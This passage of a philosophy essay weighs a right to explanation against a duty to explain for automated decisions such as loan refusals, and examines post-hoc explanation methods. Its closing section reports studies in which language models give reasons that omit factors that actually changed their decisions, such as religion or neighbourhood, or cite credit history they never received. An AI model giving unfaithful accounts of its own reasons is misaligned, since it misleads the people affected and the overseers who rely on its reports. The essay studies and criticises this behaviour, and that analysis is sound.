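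The EU's highest court moved in this direction in February 2025, when it held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that they are not entitled to the algorithm itself or to a formula they cannot use. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person receives. Companies can provide such an explanation, though it is less than Taylor thinks people need.

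Sometimes engineers will have given a model hundreds of variables and have no idea why loan history matters. The bank would then honestly have to say that loan history predicts repayment and that it did not look into why. That is still a reason, and the applicant can object that it is a poor one.

If an explanation is impossible, nobody can have a duty to give it, so replacing the right with a duty does not help. This objection affects some accounts of duty more than others. Brand and Nannini want the officer to know what supports each score, which requires the kind of explanation that Taylor thinks is unavailable. Much of what Lazar asks for, such as who authorised the system and what data its builders used, does not depend on explaining any score.

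### Judging by results

Taylor proposes judging opaque systems by what happens to people rather than by why the systems decide as they do. For example, when the pandemic closed exam halls in 2020, many British pupils received calculated grades. The calculation used each school's expected performance and gave lower grades to pupils from underperforming schools. Taylor argues that consistently favouring the rich is enough to condemn a system. Taylor compares this approach to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on what misogynists feel.

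Checking outcomes works well for harms that show up in a pattern. The philosopher Maya Krishnan has argued that people can detect discrimination from the distribution of outcomes, without explaining the model. But this works badly for mistakes about one person, because one mistyped debt would leave the bank's overall figures looking the same. Even in the exam case, people objected partly to the rule, since a low grade looks very different to a pupil who knows that it reflects the school's record as well as the pupil's own work.

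Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect people's autonomy or ensure fairness, and leaves this for a fuller proposal. The approach also creates duties, because outsiders can judge a lender's results only if the lender records them and lets somebody see them. Taylor would therefore replace a duty to explain individual decisions with a duty to disclose their aggregate results. A lender seems to owe this second duty much more to the public than to an applicant.

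### When nobody knows the criteria in advance

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, accept that explanations are possible but think good ones can have drawbacks. To serve self-advocacy, they argue, an explanation must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it. Both requirements conflict with accuracy in decisions where people have to discover the right criteria as they go.

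Suppose a company is hiring someone to run its first office abroad. It advertises for a person who speaks the local language and has at least five years of management experience. Ana has nine years and Ben has five. In the interview, Ben asks who will repair the machines when they break. The panel realises that the job will depend on finding good local suppliers, which nobody had thought of when writing the advertisement. Ben talks convincingly about finding suppliers and Ana does not, so the panel hires Ben.

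Ana asks why Ben got the job. The panel can truthfully tell her that he seemed better at dealing with suppliers, but this was an impression from one conversation and she cannot check it. It could instead mention a certificate Ben happens to hold, which she could check, but that is not why he was hired. If the panel had to give her a reason that was both true and checkable, the safest way to avoid a complaint from her would have been to stick to the advertisement, count years of experience and hire Ana, even though she was the wrong person for the job.

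Cordasco and Véliz think a similar trade-off applies to AI systems. For instance, a model trained on past managers' careers might find a useful combination of traits that nobody has a name for, but it couldn't use that combination if the company restricted it to a list of approved criteria. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right, because demanding full explanations would systematically make decisions worse.

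How much accuracy a company would lose is an empirical question, and the panel may overestimate its own judgement. Sarbin's counsellors interviewed the students and still predicted their grades no better than a simple formula did. An interviewer who claims to have discovered a new criterion may just be justifying a liking for Ben. But predicting grades is a familiar task with an agreed measure of success, unlike opening an office abroad, so the study doesn't settle Cordasco and Véliz's main case.

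Vredenburgh could also lower her demands. Ana could use an explanation she cannot verify to learn about suppliers before her next application, even if she could not prove that the panel had treated her unfairly. Vredenburgh already accepts more abstract explanations when the decision is about a job. Many institutions also apply criteria fixed in advance. In Australia, for example, the law set the amount of benefit a claimant was due, so the government did not have to discover it. Cordasco and Véliz's argument therefore leaves room for a right in areas like welfare. This right is narrower than the one Vredenburgh wants, but it covers many of her best examples.

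A duty to explain for the sake of Ana's self-advocacy would make the company's decisions less accurate to the same degree as a right would, so the objection applies equally to both. A requirement to explain is easier to defend on other grounds, and Cordasco and Véliz allow that people are sometimes entitled to full explanations for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. If Ana has evidence that the panel passed her over because she is a woman, the company should have to account for its choice, even if having to do so makes future panels more cautious. These grounds could support a duty or a right equally well.

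### Justifying instead of explaining

Some critics would give the applicant a right to a justification instead of an explanation. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that this right is what really matters to people. An explanation, as they use the term, should give the motivating reasons behind a decision, which opaque models cannot supply. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can work out for themselves by moral argument.

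They imagine Tom, a Black patient who is 57th of 100 in a queue for a kidney. The first 50 places belong to white patients, all of them at least twenty years older than the Black patients and in worse health. No explanation of how the algorithm works would make this acceptable to Tom. The hospital would have to justify his place by factors such as how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he could expect to live afterwards, and in this case it would struggle to do so. They also imagine a transparent algorithm that ranks patients sensibly, except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody should trust this algorithm, even though everybody can understand it.

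Babic and colleagues think we should treat algorithms the way American appellate judges treat trial judges. An appellate judge asks whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound, and does not usually ask what moved the trial judge, who may be a former prosecutor sympathetic to the police. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, add that understanding why a decision is correct does more for fairness, trust, planning and people's ability to contest decisions than seeing an algorithm's inner workings.

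This account describes well what a patient in Tom's position most wants to hear, but it still requires some explanation. Babic and colleagues suggest that race should perhaps never enter into the ranking, whatever the consequences. To find out whether it did, someone has to investigate how the algorithm produced the ranking, because a list of good reasons for the result will not show this. They also admit in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. A bribed judge can still give good reasons for a ruling, just as an officer who dislikes an applicant's accent can cite the applicant's real debts.

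The comparison with appeals raises another difficulty, because appellate judges normally accept the facts as the trial court found them. A reviewer who accepted the bank's figure of 12,000 for the applicant's debts would find the refusal justified and never notice that the applicant owed 1,200. Justification protects people against such errors only if they can see and dispute the facts it relies on, which is much of what defenders of a right to explanation were asking for.

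Babic and colleagues do not settle when anyone has a duty to justify a decision. They think it would be silly to require a justification for every trade that an algorithm makes on a stock exchange, but that a patient who is refused scarce medical care might have a rights-based claim to one. In cases between these, people could apply for a justification but would not receive one automatically. Babic and colleagues defend justifying decisions because it restrains power, makes decision-makers stop and think, and acknowledges the dignity of the person who loses out. Only the last reason requires anyone to address that person, since a hospital could restrain its own power by justifying its rankings to an ethics committee. So their proposal changes what people should receive but does little to settle whether rights or duties are the better grounding.

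### Whether people do any better

Demanding explanations of automated decisions may seem unfair, since people are not very good at explaining their own. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that people are often wrong about what moved them and invent respectable reasons afterwards. For example, a loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant over a scruffy one and sincerely believe that the decision was based on their debts. Zerilli and colleagues worry that regulators are holding automated systems to a standard that no human could meet, and that this could keep useful systems out of the areas with most to gain. They still support some sort of right to explanation, but they want it to require the practical reasons that people ordinarily give one another rather than an account of the system's inner workings.

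In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that AI systems may be as transparent as people, but denies that this makes it a mistake to demand more transparency. Hill argues that people's hidden mental processes evolved slowly and are much the same from one person to the next, so we know roughly how they go wrong. Opaque AI systems, by contrast, differ widely in their data and design, and change quickly. Hill fears that they will discriminate in new ways and hide it in new ways, and takes seriously the view that some could endanger humanity as a whole.

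Hill is probably too generous to people, whose prejudices vary a lot between times and places. The argument is still a good reason to examine AI systems more closely than loan officers. It is a weaker reason to send the results to applicants, who can't easily spot a new form of discrimination from one refusal. Developers and inspectors would need to look for it, so Hill's reply supports a duty to the public more than a right of the person affected by the decision.

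If people's explanations are unreliable, perhaps parity also means that institutions should demand more of people, for instance by having officers write down their reasons before they learn the score. The evidence is more awkward for Brand and Nannini, who think an explanation lets officers act on reasons of their own. If officers often misjudge their own reasons, reading an explanation may just give them something plausible to say. Vredenburgh's right is less exposed to this problem than their duty, because it does not usually require motivating reasons.

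The bioethicist Alex London made a more forceful version of the argument in 2019. Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, such as paracetamol, an example from Babic and colleagues. London argues that in fields where causal knowledge is this incomplete, putting explanation ahead of accuracy leaves some patients with undiagnosed diseases and others with needless tests. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, traces the argument to a duty to prevent harm to patients. The argument therefore applies directly to duties of explanation. A hospital that owes its patients explanations also owes them competent treatment, and most patients would choose the treatment over the explanation.

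Buijsman replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because the people who use it may trust it too little or too much. London's argument from medicine is also about fields where nobody understands the causes. It does not apply to lenders and welfare offices, which know a fair amount about why people miss payments or qualify for benefits.

### Refusing to use the system

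A bank that cannot explain a decision is excused only if it could not have avoided being in that position. Similarly, someone who promises to return a book and then burns it cannot use the impossibility of returning it as an excuse. Robbins (2019) argues along these lines in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, although the paper's stated target is the popular principle that AI must be explicable.

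Robbins thinks the principle should apply the requirement to decisions rather than systems. A parent asks a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing, and would never demand that the child be "explicable" in general. Similarly, refusing a loan needs an explanation, but blocking a credit card after a suspicious purchase does not, because the customer can confirm the purchase and carry on. Robbins concludes that nobody should leave a decision that needs explaining to an opaque model, and that anyone who wants to automate such a decision should write the criteria into an ordinary program.

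A bank can break this duty on the day it signs the contract for the software, and the objection from impossibility does not apply to it. Douglas similarly argues in Tech Policy Press that if the right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models, that may be a reason to limit automated decisions rather than to give up the right.

Robbins also argues that a "catch-22" makes explicable machine learning pointless. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant, and the explanation is that the applicant is short and lives in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood. To see that this is unacceptable, a person must already know which considerations are acceptable. But then, Robbins says, the bank could have written those considerations into a program instead of using machine learning.

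Babic and colleagues point out that a law school might know that it should consider only college grades and admission test scores without knowing how to combine them to find the best students, and that machine learning can help with this. Similarly, a bank can know that debt and income are both relevant and still need data to learn that 1,000 of debt should raise the estimated risk by 0.02. The simple linear model from the loan case learns its weights from data and remains easy to explain, so Robbins's duty need not force banks to return to rules that somebody made up.

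The duty is harder to defend when it reduces accuracy. If an opaque model finds more tumours than any method that doctors can explain, a hospital that refused to use it would be letting patients down. A consistent ban on inexplicable decisions would also rule out the company panel that hired Ben, along with the software, because the panel could not give a full and checkable account of its choice either. The duty is most plausible where someone can state the criteria beforehand and a simpler model does nearly as well. Buijsman notes that studies have found no clear inverse relation between explainability and accuracy, which suggests that simpler models often do nearly as well, though it does not show that one would for any particular bank.

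Where the opaque model is better, a compromise may be possible. Buijsman proposes giving the model a supporting role, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to it. Robbins describes a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a likely cardiac arrest. It recognises 93 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average. The operator still decides what to do and can explain why. Robbins considers the program harmless, because an operator who receives no alert is no worse off than before, but also reports a colleague's worry that operators might stop listening for themselves. A bank could similarly use an opaque model to pick out refusals that deserve a second look, while its officers decide by published criteria.

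None of this favours duties over rights. If a bank owes applicants a duty not to let an inexplicable model decide about them, they have a correlative right that it not do so. Article 22 of the GDPR already grants a similar right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The sceptics' argument from impossibility may defeat an unconditional right to be told why, but people can still claim that a bank must either explain its refusals or make them another way.

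## Whether the duty or the right comes first

Most objections to a right to explanation also apply to a matching duty to explain. Brand and Nannini accept May's remark that the right and the duty are a single relation, yet they also hold that duties take precedence over rights. They cannot mean that the bank could have a duty to explain while the applicant had no right to an explanation, since their own account rules that out.

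Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, makes the same concession, calling a creditor's right and a debtor's duty two sides of the same coin, but concludes that the right is "somehow prior to, or more basic than" the duty. Correlativity doesn't show that either the right or the duty comes first.

A duty can come before a right in three senses. It comes first logically if it can exist without the right, in justification if it explains why the right exists, and in practice if people act better when they think in terms of the duty. Brand and Nannini have given up the logical claim, so their remaining claim must be about justification or practice.

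### Which can exist without the other

Rights and duties correlate in fewer cases than it seems. In 1913 Hohfeld divided what people call rights into four kinds and paired each with the other party's corresponding position.

| The applicant has | The bank has | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | A duty | The bank must explain the refusal |
| A liberty | No claim | The applicant may try another lender, and the bank cannot complain |
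| A power | A liability | The applicant can release the bank from its duty to explain |
| An immunity | A disability | The bank cannot end its duty by rewriting its terms |

Each row holds by definition, but no row implies another. An applicant could have a claim to an explanation without the power to give it up. People who disagree about the "right to explanation" may therefore agree about the claim and disagree about the powers and immunities that go with it.

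Duties in general do seem able to exist without rights. Feinberg's example is a driver who must stop at a red light, although no particular person can claim the stop as their due. Weil goes further in *The Need for Roots*, written in 1943, where she says that a man alone in the universe would have obligations but no rights. But some of these obligations would be duties to himself, and under Hohfeld's formula he would then have rights against himself.

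Not everyone accepts the easy cases either. Cruft reports that the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer matches every duty with a right, even the duty to be charitable. On Kramer's view, the people who might benefit from charity hold that right "disjunctively", roughly as one or another of them. De Kenessey (2019) argues that owing something to a person differs from that person's having a right to it, at least as moral and political philosophers usually understand rights. On this view, the bank might owe the applicant an explanation to which the applicant had no right. Brand and Nannini can't adopt this view without giving up May's remark.

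There may also be rights without duties. Feinberg has some sympathy for manifestos that announce a right to paid holidays even in countries too poor to provide them. He thinks people in need have a kind of claim "against the world", even if no one in particular has a duty to meet it yet, but he defends calling this claim a right only as forgivable rhetoric. The loan applicant's case is different because a particular bank refused the application. If the bank has a duty to the applicant, neither the duty nor the right comes first in the logical sense.

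### Which explains the other

Even when two facts always occur together, it may be that only one explains the other. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, or the length from the height, but only the height explains the length.

Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, thinks rights explain duties in a similar way. He defines someone as having a right if, other things being equal, an aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason to hold somebody else to a duty. Interests therefore explain rights, which in turn explain duties. Vredenburgh argues for the applicant in much the same way, starting from an interest and weighing it against the burden on others. Raz calls rights "intermediate conclusions" in such arguments. They are useful because people who disagree about why explanations matter can still agree that applicants have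 a right to them, and then work out what banks must do.

Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2024* (2024), a set of lecture notes, explains how this differs from Hohfeld's notion of a right. Hohfeld identifies a right by its duties, so changing the duties changes the right, whereas for Raz the right can stay the same while its duties change. Rights in Raz's sense by definition come before the duties they support, while rights in Hohfeld's sense can't come before their duties. To that extent the dispute about priority is verbal, but there is still a real question about whether the applicant's interests or something else justifies the bank's duty.

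One difficulty for Raz is that an interest doesn't seem to be enough to create a duty. Pomona College's *Interests, rights, and duties* points out that a child's interest in education is the same whether or not a society can afford schools, but that people who must choose between schools and food may have no duty to build any. Similarly, someone who applies to a village credit union has as much interest in an explanation as someone who applies to a large bank. Raz can say that a general right exists even when conflicting considerations defeat some of the particular duties it would otherwise support. That is coherent, but it makes the general right less informative, because we could know that applicants have it and still not know whether the credit union has to explain anything.

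Preda (2024) argues that rights justified in Raz's way lose their peremptory force, which is their ability to settle what someone must do rather than count as one more consideration. Raz thinks rights have this force because duties do, and a duty replaces some of the competing reasons. But before deciding whether the bank has a duty, somebody has to weigh its costs of explaining a decision against the applicant's interest in an explanation. An applicant who invokes the right can't then treat those costs as irrelevant, because they helped determine whether the right gave the bank a duty.

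The interest need not matter only for the applicant's own sake, although Cruft, in *Human Rights as Rights*, takes Raz's definition to imply that every right is justified by what it does for its holder. In Raz's example, journalists' right to protect their sources rests on their interest in gathering information, which is worth protecting because it serves the public. An applicant might have a right to an explanation partly because people who contest their refusals help to keep lenders honest. Lazar's concern for the public could then support an individual right.

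Kantian views start from obligation instead. On such a view, as Raz describes it, John might owe Judy respect simply because he himself is a person, not because respecting her serves her interests. Raz says that considerations of this kind establish duties without corresponding rights, though he doubts that the duty of respect is such a duty.

On Brand and Nannini's account, a shared moral law comes first and produces the claim and the duty together. They may seem to have a duty-first view of this sort because they derive duties from an authority that both parties share. But their example of the small business owner starts with the owner's demand, and the bank's employees "thus" have the correlated duty.

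Weil gives Brand and Nannini little support either. Soon after the sentence they quote, she writes that the words "rights" and "obligations" only express "differences in point of view", and that all obligations stem from people's vital needs. Her model is the duty to feed a starving person on one's doorstep, and she counts liberty, the ability to choose, as a need of the soul comparable to food. She does think that the underlying obligation to respect people rests on nothing in this world. But what that obligation requires depends on what people need, which is close to Raz's starting point, though Raz puts a right between the need and the duty.

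Brand and Nannini's argument does put duty first in the part about the loan officer. The officer has to understand the score to act as an agent, and this justification doesn't depend on the applicant's interests.

### Which guides people better

Weil's best argument for putting obligations first is practical. She says a right has an effect only when other people recognise an obligation to the person who has it. The teachers in Washington could insist that they had a right to know how IMPACT had scored them, but they would not get an explanation until somebody in the school district accepted an obligation to give one.

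Weil also claims that an obligation nobody recognises keeps its full force, whereas a right nobody recognises "is not worth very much". This contrast is less convincing because it compares the existence of an obligation with the usefulness of a right. An unrecognised obligation doesn't get anyone an explanation either, and a moral right can exist while everyone ignores it.

Obligations have the advantage of specifying what people must do. A loan officer can't tell from "applicants have a right to an explanation" whether to write the letter, but can from "write to every applicant you refuse". Weil would insist on addressing the officer and the managers rather than the bank, because she thinks only individual human beings have obligations. Brand and Nannini, by contrast, hold that groups can have duties. Weil's view makes it harder for people to avoid responsibility by blaming their institution,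 but someone still has to decide which of them must write the letter.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has made the best-known version of this complaint, in debates about human rights. Everybody has a duty not to torture, so a torture victim knows whom to accuse. But if a person has a right to food, it may be unclear who has to supply it until some institution assigns the job. O'Neill objects to proclaiming rights that nobody in particular must honour. In the loan case, the officer, the bank and the outside firm could all agree that applicants have a right to an explanation, yet the officer might send the applicant to the bank, the bank might send them to the firm, and the firm might cite its trade-secret policy.

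Tomalty (2014), in *The force of the claimability objection to the human right to subsistence*, considers two answers to this "claimability objection": that a right need not be claimable to exist, and that the right to subsistence is claimable after all. Tomalty thinks that neither works on the usual understanding of the right, but that a "practical" understanding offers a way to defend it. The applicant's case is easier because a loan refusal always comes from some lender, whereas hunger need not involve a refusal by anyone. The bank is an obvious place to lodge the claim, and it can pursue the developer itself.

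*Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction* argues, however, that whether someone can claim a right depends on more than who bears the duty, and that O'Neill's target should be abstract rights. For example, a bank that knows it must explain a decision may still not know whether to reveal its cut-off, the applicant's figures or its reasons for using them. But a duty "to make AI explainable" is just as abstract, so starting with duties doesn't solve a problem of vagueness.

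Raz would also defend rights whose duty-bearers are unknown. Someone can know that every child has a right to education without knowing whether the parents or the community must pay for it. Thinking about the purpose of the right then helps to settle who should. A right also has no fixed list of duties that go with it, since new circumstances can create new ones. Raz's example is about explanation. The right to political participation is old, but he thinks that governments with enormous modern bureaucracies have acquired a duty to publish their plans in advance and their reasons once they have decided. English law imposed no such duty when he was writing. He called it a moral duty, and thought the existing right gave Parliament and the courts a reason to turn it into law.

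The same thing could happen with lending. When a bank manager made every decision, an applicant's right to contest a refusal might have required only that the manager answer questions. Now that the bank buys its lending model from another firm, the same right might require the bank to negotiate for documentation and the firm to provide it. A rule written for bank managers would not have included either duty.

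This answers O'Neill fairly well, but it doesn't show that rights adapt better than duties. Weil says that people perform the same obligations in different ways as their circumstances change. A general duty to treat applicants fairly could also come to require documentation. Both the general right and the general duty are more adaptable than a specific instruction, but less useful to an officer handling a refusal. A bank needs the general principle to design its procedures and the specific instruction to carry them out.

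### A world where nobody can claim

Feinberg's case for rights starts with an imaginary society called Nowheresville. Its people are as kind and conscientious as human beings can be, and they have duties to obey the law and to be charitable. They even have a notion of desert, so teachers try to give students the grades they deserve and masters reward good servants. But nobody there has any rights, so a servant who gets no reward has no grounds for complaint. Rewards are like tips as people originally understood them, gifts that a waiter could not demand.

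Feinberg then adds promises, contracts and marriages, but the people who make these commitments owe them to God or to some sovereign rather than to one another. Hobbes thought of a ruler's duty to treat subjects well in this way, as a duty to God alone. A ruler who harmed the subjects would have to repent to God but would have done them no wrong. Feinberg compares this to a small boy who kicks his brother and is willing to apologise to their father. The boy resents having to apologise to his brother, because that would mean treating him as someone with a standing of his own.

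Many applicants might be satisfied with a bank in Nowheresville, an imagined world without rights. Its officers might explain refusals out of kindness, or because a regulator required it. But if an officer forgot, the applicant would have no right to demand an explanation and could only hope for better luck next time. The bank would apologise to the regulator rather than to the applicant.

Feinberg thinks the missing element is the activity of claiming. Anyone can claim that an umbrella is yours, but only you or your representative can claim the umbrella. In law, claiming the umbrella can change what happens next, whereas a bystander's remark that it is yours may be mere commentary. Feinberg connects the ability to claim with self-respect, and suggests that respect for persons may simply be respect for their rights. A person can also have a claim before anyone has shown that it is valid.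 An applicant with a statement showing debts of 1,200 instead of 12,000 has a case that deserves a hearing, even if the bank refused for some other good reason.

Self-respect may not depend on being able to make claims, according to further notes from Pomona College. People in Nowheresville can still criticise those who mistreat them, and criticism is also a way of standing up for oneself. Neither a criticism nor a claim physically stops anyone from leaving trash in your yard. This seems right, so Feinberg probably overstates what claiming does for a person's dignity. But the difference between criticising and claiming matters when the other party would rather not respond. A bank can accept that it has behaved badly and still do nothing for the critic, but if it accepts the applicant's claim, it accepts that it owes the applicant something.

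The Nowheresville thought experiment is the best argument for including rights in an account of explanation, but it doesn't show that rights come before directed duties. Nowheresville is a place where no one has claims, and if its banks had duties to their applicants, the applicants would have claims. The thought experiment is therefore an objection to relying entirely on a duty to lend responsibly, or on a duty to the public. It isn't an objection to the duties Brand and Nannini propose, which are directed, except where their argument supports only an explanation to the officer.

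Sinclair (2017) argues in *The Claimability of Directed Duties* that people owe one another some duties that nobody can claim, because performing them in response to an authoritative demand would undermine their value. A thank-you letter, for example, may be worth less if the recipient insisted on it. But an applicant who is refused a loan can use an explanation to correct a figure, even if the bank provides it reluctantly.

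### Four questions about the loan

Even if the bank's duty is a directed one, we still need to explain what makes it owed to the applicant. May calls this the "direction problem" and finds serious difficulties in all three types of theory he discusses. According to control theories, a duty is owed to the party who can waive or enforce it. According to demand theories, it is owed to the party with standing to demand its performance, and according to interest theories, to the party whose interests it serves. The loan case seems simple because the applicant plausibly fits all three descriptions, but it gets harder when the officer and the public also have something at stake.

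Suppose the applicant tells the bank that no explanation is needed. Feinberg says that a right-holder can usually release the other party, though not from any separate duty to obey the law. But on Raz's account, the right to education supports a duty to provide schooling whether or not a particular child wants it, so having a right doesn't always include the power to waive it. Whether the applicant can waive the explanation doesn't depend on whether we speak of a right or a directed duty, because releasing the bank would end both.

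Whether an applicant can waive an explanation depends on its purpose. If it is meant to help the applicant plan, the applicant can usually decline it. If the officer needs it to act as an agent, or the public needs it to check on lenders, the applicant has no power to excuse the bank from giving it. Vredenburgh's argument gives a good reason not to honour a clause in the application form that waives all future explanations, since people who cannot avoid lenders cannot easily refuse their terms. In Hohfeld's vocabulary, applicants might have the power to waive an explanation after being refused a loan, but not in advance.

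If the bank deletes every applicant's figures an hour after scoring them, then by the time the applicant asks about the refusal, nobody can discover that a clerk typed 12,000. Raz's account can explain why the deletion wrongs the applicant, since the interest that supports a right to an explanation also supports a duty to keep the figures. The deletion arguably also wrongs applicants who never ask, because someone can have a claim without using it or even knowing about it.

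Calling this a breach of a directed duty to the applicant would mean the same thing. But if the bank owes explanations only to the public, then the public is the wronged party, and if the bank has only an undirected duty to lend responsibly, it has acted wrongly without wronging anybody. The argument about the officer's agency gives the strangest result, because an officer who understood the score before approving the refusal had everything that argument requires. Deleting the files later would not breach a duty based on it, so Brand and Nannini would need a further reason to require the bank to keep them.

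The best argument for putting duties first seems to be that the bank can have a duty before anyone applies. Suppose it chooses its model in January and takes its first applications in March. In January there are no applicants to have rights, yet the bank surely shouldn't buy a model whose decisions it won't be able to explain.

The people who will apply in March already exist, however, and a right can belong to anyone who might apply. Raz allows that the duties a right supports may be conditional, such as a duty to explain a refusal if one occurs. A bank with that duty has a reason in January to make sure it can explain refusals in March. Feinberg sees nothing odd in general rights that create duties towards hundreds of millions of people. A right therefore binds the bank as early as a directed duty does.

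An undirected duty could justify slightly more criticism than applicants' rights could. If the bank bought a model that could not be explained and went out of business in February, someone who believed in a duty of responsible lending could say that it had already acted wrongly, while someone who believed only in applicants' rights could say at most that it had put their claims at risk. They might disagree about whether to criticise the managers, but they would agree about what the bank should have bought.

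If the bank never explains the refusal, the applicant can demand the explanation and, if the figures were wrong, a new decision. A regulator can demand that the bank obey its rules, but any apology is still due to the applicant. *Rights and Demands* (2025), a reply to the philosopher Frances Kamm, goes further and treats one person's duty to another as equivalent to the other's standing to demand the action. On that view, denying that the applicant may demand an explanation is the same as denying that the bank owes the applicant one.

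The connection is probably looser than this. Cruft notes that everyone may demand that a would-be murderer stop, although the duty not to kill is owed to the intended victim. He also notes that people have duties to babies, who can't demand anything. When a welfare office refuses care for a disabled child, a parent may have to make the demand, but the office has still wronged the child. So this question separates duties owed to the applicant from duties owed to the public or to no one, though it doesn't always identify the right-holder. It doesn't separate the applicant's right from the bank's duty to the applicant.

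It is also awkward for Brand and Nannini, whose argument is meant to move beyond rights. They describe a binding obligation to develop and use tools that help people meet their existing duties. If the bank owes this obligation to the loan officer, who needs the tools to avoid becoming an instrument of the system, then by correlativity the officer has a new right to them. The officer could refuse to approve the score of 0.31 until someone explained it.

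## What explanations achieve in practice

A loan officer who asks why an opaque model gave a score will often get a post-hoc explanation. Arguments for a right to explanation and for a duty to explain both depend on explanations being accurate enough to use and on people using them well.

### One model, different reasons

LIME, a leading post-hoc method, explains one decision at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of an application, for example with a little more debt or a little less income, and runs them through the opaque model. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real application, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

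Babic and colleagues point out that two loan applicants, Steve and Stacey, would get different weights from the same model. The weights differ because a straight line that touches a curve at one point can't follow it everywhere.

Suppose the bank's new model starts everyone at a risk of 0.07 and adds the larger of two amounts, which are 0.02 for each 1,000 of debt and 0.04 for each missed payment. The bank still refuses anyone above 0.25. These invented figures give three applicants the same score:

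| Applicant | Debt | Missed payments | Score | Formula that fits similar cases | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve | 12,000 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 + 0.02 × debt in thousands | Debt |
| Stacey | 2,000 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.07 + 0.04 × missed payments | Missed payments |
| Sam | 12,000 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.07 + 0.02 × debt in thousands | Debt |

Each formula is accurate for small changes to that person's application, but Sam's is wrong for larger ones. If Sam pays off 4,000, the formula predicts a score of 0.23, low enough for approval. But the missed payments now add more to the score than the debt does, so the model gives Sam 0.27 and the bank refuses again.

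This is a problem for Vaassen, who wants applicants to know which changes would reliably get them a different decision. LIME is most reliable for small changes, and a refused applicant may need a large one. Steve's explanation doesn't mention missed payments, so Brand and Nannini's officer could sincerely adopt debt as the reason for refusing him without learning the rule the bank applies to everyone. Vredenburgh's proposal works better, because she wants engineers to approximate the model's general rules and test the approximation on new cases. In this example, they could state the whole rule in a sentence.

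SHAP, another leading method, divides a score among the factors as friends might divide a taxi fare. In an example from Babic and colleagues, Alice has a better passenger rating than Bob. If she orders the taxi, it costs 10 dollars, and adding him costs another 10. If he orders it, it costs 15, and adding her costs 5. Alice therefore adds either 10 or 5 to the fare, and Bob adds either 10 or 15. Averaging these amounts gives Alice a share of 7.50 and Bob a share of 12.50. SHAP treats debt, income and the other factors as the passengers, and the score as the fare.

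Babic and colleagues call explanations of this kind rationalisations. The term seems too harsh for Steve's explanation, since his debt did cause his refusal. It is fairer for Sam's, because Sam would also have needed to hear about the missed payments.

### Reasons that language models state

A lender could instead use a language model, which can explain its decisions in ordinary English. These explanations read much like a loan officer's, but they may leave out something that affected the decision.

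In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on decisions about loans, hiring and university admissions. They made pairs of applications meant to differ in only one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. They then looked for factors that pushed decisions in one direction but that the model gave as a reason in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

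In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when they belonged to a minority religion. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive against one applicant but outweighed by good credit for the other. Five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions by up to 2.8 points, usually without mentioning gender. Two favoured applications written in formal language, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

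These effects are small on average, so most applicants would have got the same decision anyway. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that an unmentioned factor can be legitimate, and that their altered applications may have differed in unintended ways. But when the factor did change the decision, the written reasons usually omitted it, even though the applicants affected are the ones who most need an accurate explanation.

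The problem can be much worse in smaller models. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models real mortgage applications that American lenders had refused. Each model received every application twice, once with details of the applicant's own neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority group, and once with details of a mostly white neighbourhood. The second neighbourhood was in the same metropolitan area and had a similar relative income. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions of each of the 8,373 pairs.

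One model refused 54.7 per cent of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but only 34.0 per cent of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a white one. Another, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the white version. Its reasons included "Other", which an applicant can do very little with, 51.3 per cent of the time for the originals and 7.7 per cent for the white versions.

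A third model, adapted for finance, cited credit history in 52.6 per cent of its refusals for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and in 45.9 per cent of those for matched white neighbourhoods. It had been given no information about credit history, so an applicant who believed this explanation might spend years repairing a record that the model had not used.

Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. One model gave "Other" as a reason 15 percentage points more often for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois than for matched white ones, and a general instruction not to discriminate widened the gap to 26 points. But lenders would probably use much larger models. The applications also lacked the credit scores and employment records that underwriters normally see, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood.

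These results support Baum and colleagues' condition that an explanation must name information that contributed to the output. They also weaken the case for a right that a bank could satisfy by forwarding whatever explanation its model generates, since an applicant can't use false reasons to plan or to contest a decision.

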